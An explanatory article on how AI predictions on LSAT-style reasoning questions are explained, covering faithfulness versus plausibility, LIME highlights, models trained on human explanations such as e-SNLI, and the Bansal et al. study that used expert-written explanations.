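# Machine-generated and expert-written explanations of AI predictions on reasoning tasks

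## What an explanation of an AI prediction is meant to do

An AI system that recommends an answer can also show a reason for it, such as a few highlighted words or a short argument. Researchers call this an explanation of the prediction, and they hope it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021, first released in 2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found "no automated method that could generate reasonable explanations" for questions from the US law-school admission test, so they showed participants explanations that people had written. This raises the questions of what makes an explanation reasonable and whether it matters that the reasons come from a person instead of the machine that gave the answer.

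An explanation of an AI prediction concerns one answer to one input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, describe it as a reply to the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?" One of their examples pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with one about the same dog running around its yard. The label is "contradiction". A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction, here perhaps "track" and "yard". A free-text explanation uses ordinary sentences, here stating that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. The input doesn't include this fact, so a reader who sees only the highlighted words has to supply it.

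People want explanations of AI predictions for different purposes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists disputing a decision, debugging a model, and getting advice when one does not know the right answer. Experiments on decision-making mostly concern advice. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope behind them, which is that a model with a right answer has good reasons for it and the explanation will reveal them. If the answer is wrong, the explanation should contain something illogical or something that contradicts what the person already knows.

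### A question in the style of the LSAT

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is the standard entrance exam for US law schools. Two of its three scored sections consist of Logical Reasoning questions, according to LawHub's *What's in the LSAT?*. Each question gives a short passage and asks something about the argument in it. The arguments come from newspapers, advertisements and everyday talk, and candidates need no technical vocabulary, according to *Logical Reasoning*, a page by LSAC, the council that runs the test. Some questions ask for a fact that would weaken an argument. This type makes up 11.3% of the test set in *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 6,138 questions from the LSAT and similar exams. The following example is invented and has four options instead of the LSAT's usual five.

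> A councillor argues that Mill Road is safer because accidents there fell by a third after a bus lane opened. Which fact most weakens this argument?
>
> (A) Traffic on the road fell by half.
>
> (B) The lane cost more than planned.
>
> (C) Drivers said they felt less safe.
>
> (D) Other towns are planning bus lanes.

The answer is A. Suppose the road used to see 30 accidents a year on a million journeys. Now it sees 20 accidents on half a million journeys, which is 40 per million. Accidents per vehicle rose by a third, since (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3.

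To reach the answer, a reader has to supply something the passage leaves out: the safety of a road means the risk on each journey, and the number of accidents also depends on how many vehicles pass. The reader then has to notice that the councillor infers a claim about risk from a count, find the option that affects that inference, and check the sizes of the changes. If traffic had fallen by only a tenth, accidents per vehicle would still have dropped by about a quarter, and the councillor would have been right. The reader must also ignore facts that may well be true but are irrelevant to safety, such as the cost of the lane.

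Option C is harder to dismiss. Here is an argument for it that might persuade someone in a hurry:

> The councillor claims that the road is safer, and the people who drive on it every day are best placed to judge that. Accident figures count only collisions, not near misses, hard braking or swerves around buses. Drivers who feel less safe are reporting those dangers. Option C therefore bears directly on the conclusion, while option A only shows that the road is quieter.

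Much of this is true, including that accident figures leave out near misses. But option C doesn't mention near misses; they appear only in the argument. A new road layout can also unsettle drivers without endangering them. The last sentence is the most misleading, because the quieter road is the fact that overturns the councillor's figures, and a reader who has not thought of risk per journey has no reason to question it.

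LSAT questions were hard for the models of 2020, and the one Bansal and colleagues used got 65% of its questions right. Such questions are no longer hard. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models the 77 questions of the officially released April 2025 test. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all of them correctly, and GPT-5 missed one. The test is still useful for studying explanations because each question has an agreed answer that can be explained in a few sentences.

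### Correct, plausible and faithful

An explanation is correct when the facts in it are true and support the answer. "Traffic fell by more than accidents did, so each journey became riskier" is a correct explanation for choosing A. If a question has only one right answer, nobody can write a correct explanation for a wrong answer, though it is easy to write a bad explanation for the right one.

An explanation is plausible when it convinces its reader. The argument for C is plausible, at least to some readers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines plausibility as seeming logical and coherent to the audience, whether or not the explanation is correct or matches the model's reasoning. Plausibility therefore also depends on the reader, and an explanation that convinces a novice may not convince an exam tutor.

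An explanation is faithful when it reports what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. If a model picked A because right answers in its training questions tended to have similar wording, a faithful explanation would mention the wording and not traffic.

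Yu and colleagues gave five language models only the four answer options, without the passage or the question. The models averaged between 41.7% and 43.2% on the test set, compared with 25% for guessing, because the options contained clues. Certain words appeared more often in right answers, and right answers were slightly longer. A model that works this way could choose A without any information about Mill Road. Even a clear, correct argument about accidents per vehicle would then have nothing to do with how the model got its answer.

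An explanation can have any one of the three properties without the other two. Suppose a model chooses answers by their wording. If it picks A and the screen shows only "(2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3", the explanation is correct, but it does not describe how the model chose, and a reader who struggles with fractions will not find it convincing. If the model picks C and a separate program, trained on human explanations, adds the argument about near misses, the explanation is plausible but neither correct nor faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of text generator as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. The model might also pick C because "safe" echoes "safer" in the passage. An explanation that reported this would be faithful, but it would not justify C or persuade anyone.

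A reader can tell whether an explanation is plausible and, with some effort, whether it is correct, but not whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test, which is whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For example, one could change option A to "Traffic on the road doubled", which supports the councillor. A model that compares accidents with traffic should then drop A, while a model that relies on wording may well keep it. If the explanation refers to accidents per vehicle and the model keeps A, the explanation has misled the observer.

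The distinction matters most when the answer is wrong. Language models can now explain their own predictions in free text, which is called self-explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that models with incorrect answers may still produce coherent but misleading justifications. In that case, a visibly bad argument would be more useful to someone seeking advice than a plausible one.

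### What a human-subject study measures

Whether explanations help people is a separate question. Sun (2026) calls this utility in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Researchers measure it in human-subject studies, where one group might answer questions alone, another might see the AI's prediction, and a third might see the prediction with an explanation.

The simplest outcome is team accuracy, the share of questions that people get right after seeing what the AI offers. Complementary performance sets a higher bar: the person and the AI together must be more accurate than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of error:

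L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that explanations had raised human accuracy mainly where the AI would have done better by itself. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%, so using the AI alone would have been most accurate. Ferrario and colleagues note limits to judging a person and an AI by whether they do better together than either does alone. An inaccurate person and an inaccurate AI can meet this standard by being slightly more accurate together, and nobody can check whether they have met it until the right answers are known.

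Accuracy alone also doesn't show how people respond to the AI's mistakes. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, define the error recovery rate as the share of wrong predictions for which the person rejects the AI's answer and picks the correct one. If the AI recommends C for Mill Road and the correct answer is A, a participant who picks C has overrelied, one who picks A has recovered the error, and one who picks B has done neither.

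These quantities fit together. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its correct predictions that people accept, and r the error recovery rate. Then

team accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and people accept 80% of its correct answers and fix 40% of its errors. Together they reach 0.48 + 0.16 = 64% accuracy. Now suppose explanations make people more trusting, so that they accept 90% of the correct answers but fix only 25% of the errors. Average accuracy is still 0.54 + 0.10 = 64%, although people now catch far fewer mistakes. The team beats the AI alone only if people fix more errors than they reject correct answers, or (1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a), where p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of its correct answers that people accept, and r is the share of its errors that they fix.

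An explanation that makes every answer more convincing leads users to accept more correct predictions but reject fewer wrong ones. To improve both, explanations of wrong predictions must look different from explanations of correct ones. This difference can be called diagnostic value, and an explanation can have it without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights don't reflect how the model works. Better decisions in a study therefore don't show that the explanations were faithful.

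Overreliance is also hard to measure. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues caution that a participant who picks C after the AI recommends it might have picked C anyway. To account for this, researchers can ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's, or compare people with and without help on the same questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a comparison of the second kind on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully raise it on the 76 it got wrong.

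Participants' reports of how they feel don't show whether an explanation did what it was meant to do. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in stages. Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's prediction, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

### Why the baseline should include the model's confidence

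Researchers cannot tell how much an explanation helps by comparing people who work alone with people who see both a prediction and an explanation, because the prediction helps too. Adding a group that sees only the prediction lets them separate the two effects. Bansal and colleagues argue for a stronger comparison, with a group that sees the prediction and the model's confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Most models can produce this number, and it tends to track how likely they are to be wrong, though the raw scores of neural networks often need adjusting first. A participant who sees option C recommended with 45% confidence already has reason to question it. An explanation takes longer to read, so it has to offer something that the number does not.

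*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that numeric confidence scores do not reliably align people's trust with what a system can do, and that they sometimes make overreliance worse. They are still the right baseline for explanations because they are so easy to provide. Without that comparison, researchers can credit explanations with a benefit that people would have got from any sign of the model's uncertainty.

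## 2016–2021: why the automated methods failed on reasoning questions

In 2020, researchers could explain a prediction automatically in two main ways. They could mark the words that most influenced it, or train a model on human explanations to write new ones. Bansal and colleagues showed participants machine-made highlights in two of their three tasks, where they judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. For the third task, which used LSAT questions, the researchers found no automated method good enough. This did not surprise them, because explanations of such questions "rely on prior knowledge and complex reasoning". The Mill Road question shows where each method would have had to get that knowledge and reasoning.

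### How LIME chooses words to highlight

Bansal and colleagues made their highlights with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, which was designed to explain any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. LIME only sends texts to the model and reads the scores, so it needs no access to the model's inner workings. It relies on the idea that even a complicated model may respond in a simple way to small changes in one text.

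Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *From LSAT*, describe how models of the time usually handled multiple-choice questions. The model reads the passage, the question and one option together, gives that option a score, and repeats this for the other options. Suppose a model has picked option A for Mill Road in this way. LIME would explain the choice as follows:

1. It lists the different words in the passage, the question and option A. There are 28, counting repeated words such as "fell" once.
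2. It makes new versions of the text by deleting words at random. One version might lack only "because", while another might keep just "accidents", "lane" and "half".
3. It gives each version to the model and records the score for option A.
4. It gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original text.
5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up a number for each word present. Only a few words, perhaps six, may have a number other than zero, and these are the words to highlight.

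In symbols, LIME looks for the formula

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the original text, f is the model's score and g is a candidate formula. Each z is a version of the text with some words deleted, and z′ represents that version as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every word kept. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the version and the original grows, and a larger σ makes it shrink more slowly. The penalty Ω(g) is infinite if the formula uses more than K words and zero otherwise. The result is the formula with at most K words that best matches the model's scores near the original text.

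A 28-word question has 2²⁸ possible versions, or about 268 million. LIME tries only a sample of them (Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one timing), so two runs on the same question can produce different highlights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because versions far from the original count for little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

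LIME can be very useful when a prediction depends on individual words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed a flaw that was not visible from the accuracy alone. It highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

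LSAT models relied on similar shortcuts. Yu and colleagues counted 25 uses of "thereby" in the answer options of ReClor's training questions, and 14 of them were in right answers, although only one option in four is right. A highlight on "thereby" could alert an engineer to such a shortcut, but it would not help someone who wants to know what weakens the councillor's argument, except as a reason to ignore the model's recommendation.

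### Two highlighted words, two kinds of logic

The correct reasoning about Mill Road compares the fall in accidents, by a third, with the fall in traffic, by half. Suppose one model makes this comparison and picks option A only if both "third" and "half" are present. A second model uses a crude shortcut and picks option A whenever it finds a fraction in the text, so either word is enough.

To see what LIME makes of them, keep the rest of the text fixed. Let z₁ be 1 if "third" is present and 0 if it is missing, and let z₂ do the same for "half". The score is 1 if the model picks A and 0 if it does not. The formula to fit is

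g = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two words and b, the intercept, is the predicted score when both are missing. There are only four versions of the text, so LIME can try them all and sampling plays no part. If all four count equally, the best weight for a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it.

When "third" is present, the model that needs both words scores 1 with "half" and 0 without it, an average of 0.5. When "third" is missing, it scores 0 in both cases. The weight of "third" is therefore 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives "half" a weight of 0.5.

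For the model that needs only one of the words "third" and "half", the scores with "third" present are 1 and 1, an average of 1. Without "third" they are 0 and 1, an average of 0.5. The weight of "third" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and "half" again gets the same weight.

The intercepts do differ. Each word is present in half of the versions, so the average prediction is b + 0.25 + 0.25, which must equal the average score. The model that needs both words has an average score of 0.25, so b = −0.25. The other model has an average score of 0.75, so b = 0.25.

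| Words present | Score if both are needed | Fitted value | Score if either is enough | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "third" only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "half" only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Highlights show only the weights of words, so they omit the intercept. A participant would see "third" and "half" marked equally strongly in both cases, although one model compares the two changes and the other only detects fractions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the simple formula imitates the model and reporting the estimate to the user. This would not distinguish the two models either, because every fitted value in the table is off by exactly 0.25. The user would learn that the formula is imperfect, but not what it misses.

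Unlike LIME, the calculation gives all four versions equal weight. Suppose instead that the full text counts 1, the versions with one word missing count 0.5 each, and the version with both missing counts 0.25. Each word then gets a weight of 2/3 if the model needs both and 1/3 if either is enough. These weights don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of model, because a model that needs both words and gives option A a score of only 0.5 when it has them also ends up with 1/3 for each. The formula that Ribeiro and colleagues print has no intercept. If the intercept b is fixed at zero and the four versions count equally, the order reverses, and each word gets 1/3 if the model needs both and 2/3 if either is enough. The strength of the highlights thus depends on settings that a participant never sees, though the two words are equally strong in every case.

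Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is far from linear even close to the text in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. Adding up words is often a fair approximation for sentiment in reviews, since "delicious" counts in favour of a beer and "stale" against it whatever else the review contains. But an LSAT argument depends on how statements relate to one another. Bansal and colleagues similarly explain that they did not use highlights on these questions because marking words in the input may not make a contradiction visible.

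### What deleting words cannot show

Even a perfect account of how "third" and "half" interact would omit the unstated premise about risk per journey. That premise appears in neither the passage nor option A, so there are no words to highlight.

Such gaps are common in LSAT questions. In one example from ReClor, drivers who always use their headlights have fewer collisions where the law leaves the choice to them, yet laws that make headlights compulsory do not reduce collisions. The candidate has to find the option that resolves the puzzle, which is that only very careful drivers use headlights when they don't have to. A highlight on "careful" points to the right place, but the reader still has to work out that the careful driving prevented the collisions and the headlights did not. Yu and colleagues classified 14.4% of their test questions as asking directly for an assumption that the argument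 needs or that would make it valid.

Deleting words can also change the argument LIME is supposed to test. Without "less", option C of the Mill Road question becomes "Drivers said they felt safe", which supports the councillor. Deleting "weakens" leaves the question without a clear task, so no option is right. The model still scores the damaged text, and LIME uses that score like any other. A low score might mean that the missing word mattered to the model's reasoning, or only that the model was never trained on such garbled questions.

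Repeated words cause another difficulty. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues record only whether a word is present or absent, so "fell" in the passage and "fell" in option A are a single item that LIME keeps or deletes as one. The argument depends on the difference between those two falls. A better test would replace "half" with "a tenth", which should make a model that reasons correctly drop option A, but LIME only removes words. A researcher could build a method that replaces them, but choosing the replacements that matter already requires understanding the argument.

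A recent experiment suggests that highlights still add little on reasoning tasks. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each. For each puzzle, the students had to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. One group of 20 saw the AI's answer with a heatmap, the visual counterpart of highlighted words. To make it, the researchers blacked out small squares of the image one at a time and recorded how much the model's score changed. They kept only the size of each change, so areas that supported the answer looked the same as areas that counted against it.

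Students without AI help got 24.6% of the puzzles right. The four groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and those who saw heatmaps did not differ significantly from those who saw only the prediction. With 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the groups did not all see predictions from the same model. Still, the result fits the problem with words, because a rule that links several panels is not located in any one part of the picture.

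### Training a model on human explanations

Free-text explanations avoid this weakness because they can state a missing premise, but it was difficult to get a model to write the right explanation. Before language models could explain an answer on request, researchers collected explanations from people and trained models to imitate them.

The largest collection was for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to an existing set of 570,000 such pairs. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The explanation is that holding a stick requires hands, so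 they cannot be empty.

The 6,325 crowd workers who wrote the explanations knew the correct label. They first highlighted the words that determined the label, then wrote a sentence using at least half of them. The sentence also had to include words they had not highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues believed that a correct explanation has to state a link between the key words. LIME highlights words without stating how they are linked.

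A model learns from such examples by predicting the human explanation one word at a time. Whenever it gives a low probability to the word that the person actually wrote, training adjusts it. Camburu and colleagues trained one model on labels and explanations together, with the combined loss

L(total) = α·L(label) + (1 − α)·L(explanation)

where a loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. They found that α = 0.6 gave the best label accuracy. The second term rewards the model for writing what a person would have written. Nothing in the formula rewards it for describing how it arrived at the label.

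Two other projects extended the approach. Rajani and colleagues (2019) collected CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and trained a language model to write similar ones. Narang, Raffel and colleagues (2020) built WT5, a large model that performed several tasks and gave a reason after its answer if the input began with the word "explain".

### Predicting first and explaining first

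WT5 and the model that Camburu and colleagues trained with the combined loss both choose an answer before generating the explanation. In Camburu's model, a classifier chooses a label, and the part that writes the explanation starts from that label. The label is always correct during training, but in use it is whatever the classifier chose, and the training included no examples of expressing doubt. In one test pair, the premise mentioned facing a camera and the hypothesis was about posing for a picture. The model overlooked the camera, chose the wrong label, and gave a reason that would have been correct if the premise had not mentioned a camera.

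On the Mill Road question, a model of this kind that chose option C would then argue for C. Its explanation would have little diagnostic value, because the model has learned to write the same way whatever the label.

The alternative is to explain first. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to write an explanation from the two sentences and another to choose the label from that explanation alone, so the label depends on the explanation. This works if the label can be inferred from the explanation, as it usually can in e-SNLI. A classifier given only the human explanations picked the right label 96.83% of the time. Some explanations, however, fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

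Generating the explanation before the label produced better explanations but slightly less accurate labels. Camburu and colleagues judged the explanations by reading the output for the first 100 test pairs, and gave partial credit to incomplete ones.

| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explains first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explains first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

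Attention, a mechanism that lets a model look back at individual words of its input while it writes, accounts for about as much of the improvement as the change of order. The first two models also differ in their settings as well as their order. Camburu and colleagues chose the predict-first model's settings for accurate labels and the explain-first models' settings for good explanations. The comparison shows that a model can write better explanations when its designers aim for them, but it doesn't establish how much the order contributes.

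Explaining first also doesn't guarantee that the explanation contains the model's reasons. The second model might rely on stock phrases instead of the argument. Many workers wrote "just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs and "… implies …" for entailment, so the model could predict the label from these phrases even if the rest of the sentence were nonsense.

### Faults in the explanations

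Some of the trouble began with the people who wrote the explanations. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations from e-SNLI and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was highest for entailment, at 19.55%, partly because workers had an incentive to write little and often gave one reason where several were needed. Other explanations merely put the premise and the hypothesis into a stock phrase. The researchers searched the whole dataset for these, found them in 11% of cases, and had workers redo them. *NILE* (2020), a later system trained on e-SNLI, still dropped every training example whose explanation contained the full premise or hypothesis, which left about 532,000 examples.

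The explanations in CoS-E were worse. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the question asks for the result of applying for a job, the answer is "being employed", and the whole explanation reads "being employed applying for job". This is ungrammatical and adds nothing to the question and answer. The misspelt phrase "rivers flow trough valleys" recurs in the collection, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, repeated it after seeing examples from CoS-E. Citing Narang and colleagues, the paper concludes that even very careful crowdsourcing often fails to produce grammatical and logically consistent explanations.

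However, poor training texts cannot be the whole problem, because about 90% of the human explanations in e-SNLI were correct, compared with 35% to 64% of the models' explanations. The predict-first model labelled 80 of the 100 pairs correctly but received credit for only about 28 of the accompanying explanations, so roughly two thirds of its correct labels lacked an adequate explanation. Its labels were as accurate as those of a similar model that gave no explanations.

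Automatic scoring did not reveal this gap. BLEU, a common measure, counts the word sequences that two texts share. The predict-first model's explanations scored 22.40 against human ones, almost the same as the 22.51 that human explanations scored against each other. But people can give the same reason in very different words, and a single wrong word can ruin an explanation that otherwise matches. Researchers therefore had to read the explanations. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that used e-SNLI for evaluation typically compared a random 50 to 100 by hand.

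In another experiment, Camburu and colleagues found evidence for the value of free-text explanations. They trained models that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise. Such a model cannot judge how the two sentences relate, but it still got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting telltale words. A similar model trained to write explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. Correct explanations are thus much harder to produce by a shortcut than correct labels. This helps readers only if they can check whether an explanation is correct, which is easy for a sentence about a stick and hard for an LSAT argument.

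### Explanations that contradict each other

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model would give two explanations that cannot both be true. They used the explain-first model with attention, which had produced the best explanations in 2018.

The search first used simple rules to turn an explanation the model had written into an incompatible statement, for example by adding "not". It then used a second model, trained to work backwards, to find a new hypothesis that might lead to this statement while the premise stayed the same. Finally, it gave the premise and the new hypothesis to the original model and checked whether that model wrote the incompatible statement.

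In one case the premise described a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis placed him outside in the snow, the model's explanation was that snowboarding is done outside. When the hypothesis said only that he was outside, the explanation was that snowboarding is not done outside, and the model labelled the premise and hypothesis a contradiction. From 9,824 test pairs, the researchers estimated that they had found about 443 distinct contradictions between explanations with realistic hypotheses, or 4.5%. The true number is probably higher, since the search was simple and could find only contradictions that its rules could construct.

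At least one explanation in each of these pairs is incorrect, but it is harder to establish whether it is also unfaithful. The model may have treated snowboarding as an indoor activity in one case and an outdoor activity in the other, which would be a fault in its reasoning. Or the explanations may have had little to do with how the model handled either case. A study participant would notice neither fault, because each explanation sounds like a statement of fact and the participant sees only one of them.

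The same test would work on the Mill Road question. A model's explanation for choosing option A might be that fewer vehicles make each accident count for more. If the option were changed to "Traffic on the road doubled", the model might reject it with the explanation that the number of vehicles doesn't affect safety. These two explanations contradict each other, but someone who saw only the first would think the model understood the argument.

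### Limits of the time and limits of the form

The automated methods failed on LSAT questions for four reasons, and not all of them still apply.

Highlights were the wrong form of output for reasoning questions. They cannot include a premise that the text leaves out, and they show which words matter without showing how they fit together. More computing power would make LIME's samples more reliable, and a better model would give it better predictions to explain, but the output would still be a set of marked words rather than an argument. Highlights still have this limit in 2026.

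Missing knowledge limited the systems of the time. Wang and colleagues found that their LSAT systems sometimes lacked facts as basic as 9:00 a.m. being in the morning. They also built a system that does some of its reasoning in explicit steps, which might seem useful as explanations. It extracts statements of the form "if α, then β" from the passage and derives new ones by two rules of logic. One turns "if α, then β" into "if not β, then not α". The other combines "if α, then β" and "if β, then γ" into "if α, then γ". For instance, the system can conclude from a passage on computers that anyone able to write an essay with a word processor has keyboarding skills. It adds such conclusions to the text that a language model reads before choosing an answer.

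This system could extract at most "if accidents fall, the road is safer" from the councillor's argument. The first rule turns that into "if the road is not safer, accidents have not fallen". Neither sentence mentions traffic, and rearranging them cannot introduce it. The reader knows from experience of roads that traffic matters, but a system of this kind would have needed to get that knowledge from outside the passage.

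The models also reasoned badly. Yu and colleagues separated their 1,000 test questions into 440 that some model could answer consistently from the options alone and 560 that none could. RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest language models they tested, got 75.5% of the first group right and 40.0% of the second. Extra training on English exams for Chinese schools raised the second figure to 54.3%, still below the 67.2% scored by a small group of graduate students. The models did poorly on some types of question, including those that ask what weakens an argument, like the one about Mill Road. Wang and colleagues found that RoBERTa got 23.1% right on the analytical reasoning questions that were then part of the LSAT, where guessing would give 20%.

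Weak reasoning in a model limits any explanation method, because when the model picks an option for its wording, there is no argument behind the choice to explain. Bansal and colleagues used a RoBERTa model trained on ReClor, so some of its answers probably had no good reasoning behind them.

The automated methods also had no suitable explanations to learn from. Each of the 4,638 training questions in ReClor has a passage, a question, four options and a correct answer, but no explanation. Crowd workers wrote the explanations for e-SNLI, but they probably could not have done the same for ReClor, since Yu and colleagues thought even writing such questions would be too hard for them. When Yu and colleagues described how a person would solve two of the questions, each description took a long paragraph, and one had to cover all four options in turn. An e-SNLI explanation usually needs only one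 sentence. Training a model to explain LSAT answers would have required many thousands of explanations written by people who are good at the test.

Researchers no longer need to collect explanations to train a model. For their 2026 study, Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each option of an LSAT question and showed participants its unedited answers. The model had the necessary background knowledge and did not first need training on LSAT explanations. Between 2016 and 2021, automated methods were limited by models that lacked this knowledge and reasoned poorly, and by missing training data.

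A free-text explanation is only loosely connected to the prediction because the model learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. It can state that safety means risk per journey whether or not this played any part in its choice of option A. LIME's weights leave out a great deal, but they are calculated from the model's responses to altered texts.

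## 2020–2021: the LSAT experiment that used expert-written explanations

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations, on tasks as different as medical diagnosis, loan defaults and trivia questions. Bansal and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that in almost all of them, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it assisted.

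### Experiments in which the AI was better alone

The study of fake hotel reviews was one of eight examples. Here are four of the others:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, a second study (accuracy) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

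For house prices, a lower figure is better. When a study contained several experiments, Bansal and colleagues picked the one in which people and the AI were closest, so they did not choose examples to suit their criticism. The only possible exception they found was a 2005 study of book recommendations, which did not compare explanations with anything as simple as showing the book's title.

Such results are hard to interpret when the AI is much more accurate than people. If people get 55% of questions right and the AI gets 86%, anything that makes people follow the AI more often, even a bad argument, will probably raise their accuracy. Researchers then cannot tell whether an explanation helped people judge the AI or merely persuaded them. People also have little to contribute, because they may also miss the questions the AI gets wrong.

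Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Someone who always copies an equally accurate AI gains no accuracy, so explanations can only help by getting people to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong.

### A pilot study on beer reviews

The researchers first ran a pilot in which 150 crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was a simple classifier that added up a weight for each word. One group of 50 workers saw its prediction and confidence. A second group also saw highlights on the words that counted most towards the predicted label, and a third saw highlights for both labels in different colours.

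Neither highlights for the predicted label nor highlights for both labels changed overall accuracy significantly. Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, highlights for the predicted label slightly raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. This effect was weaker with highlights for both labels, presumably because they made people consider the alternative. For example, if a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted can easily stop before reaching the complaint.

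After the pilot, Bansal and colleagues added two kinds of explanation. Adaptive explanations include the case for a second answer only when the model's confidence is low. The researchers compare this approach to an efficient assistant who admits doubts and argues for alternatives only when unsure. They also added expert-written explanations, because some participants had found the highlights confusing and wanted better ones. They intended the expert-written explanations as an upper bound on explanation quality.

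### A model trained on ReClor

For the LSAT part of the study, Bansal and colleagues used a RoBERTa model trained on ReClor. About 91% of ReClor's questions come from real LSAT exams or real GMAT exams, the business school equivalent, and the rest come from practice exams. The original questions have five options, and Yu and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each. They sorted the test questions into 17 types. In the most common type, the reader must identify a flaw in an argument.

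RoBERTa suited the experiment because it answered such questions about as well as educated people. Its larger version got 55.6% of ReClor's test questions right, or 65.1% after extra training on English exams for Chinese schools. Ten graduate students, answering ten questions each, averaged 63%.

RoBERTa with the extra training and the students had similar averages, but each outscored the other on different questions. On the questions that Yu and colleagues found models could answer from the options alone, RoBERTa got 78.9% right and the students 57.1%. On the remaining questions, the students were ahead by about 13 points. The group of students was small, but the pattern suggests that people and the model could have corrected some of each other's mistakes.

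For their experiment, Bansal and colleagues took 20 questions from a 2017 LSAT preparation book. They checked that the questions were hard to find online and were not in the training data. They used only 20 because each question took participants about a minute, compared with 17 seconds for a review. The model got 13 of the 20 right (65%), and people in a pilot got 67%.

### Who wrote the explanations

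The preparation book explained why each correct answer was correct, and one of the researchers shortened these explanations to at most two sentences. The book did not explain the other options, so the researchers wrote an argument supporting each of them. The 20 questions had four options each, which gave 20 arguments for right answers and 60 for wrong ones.

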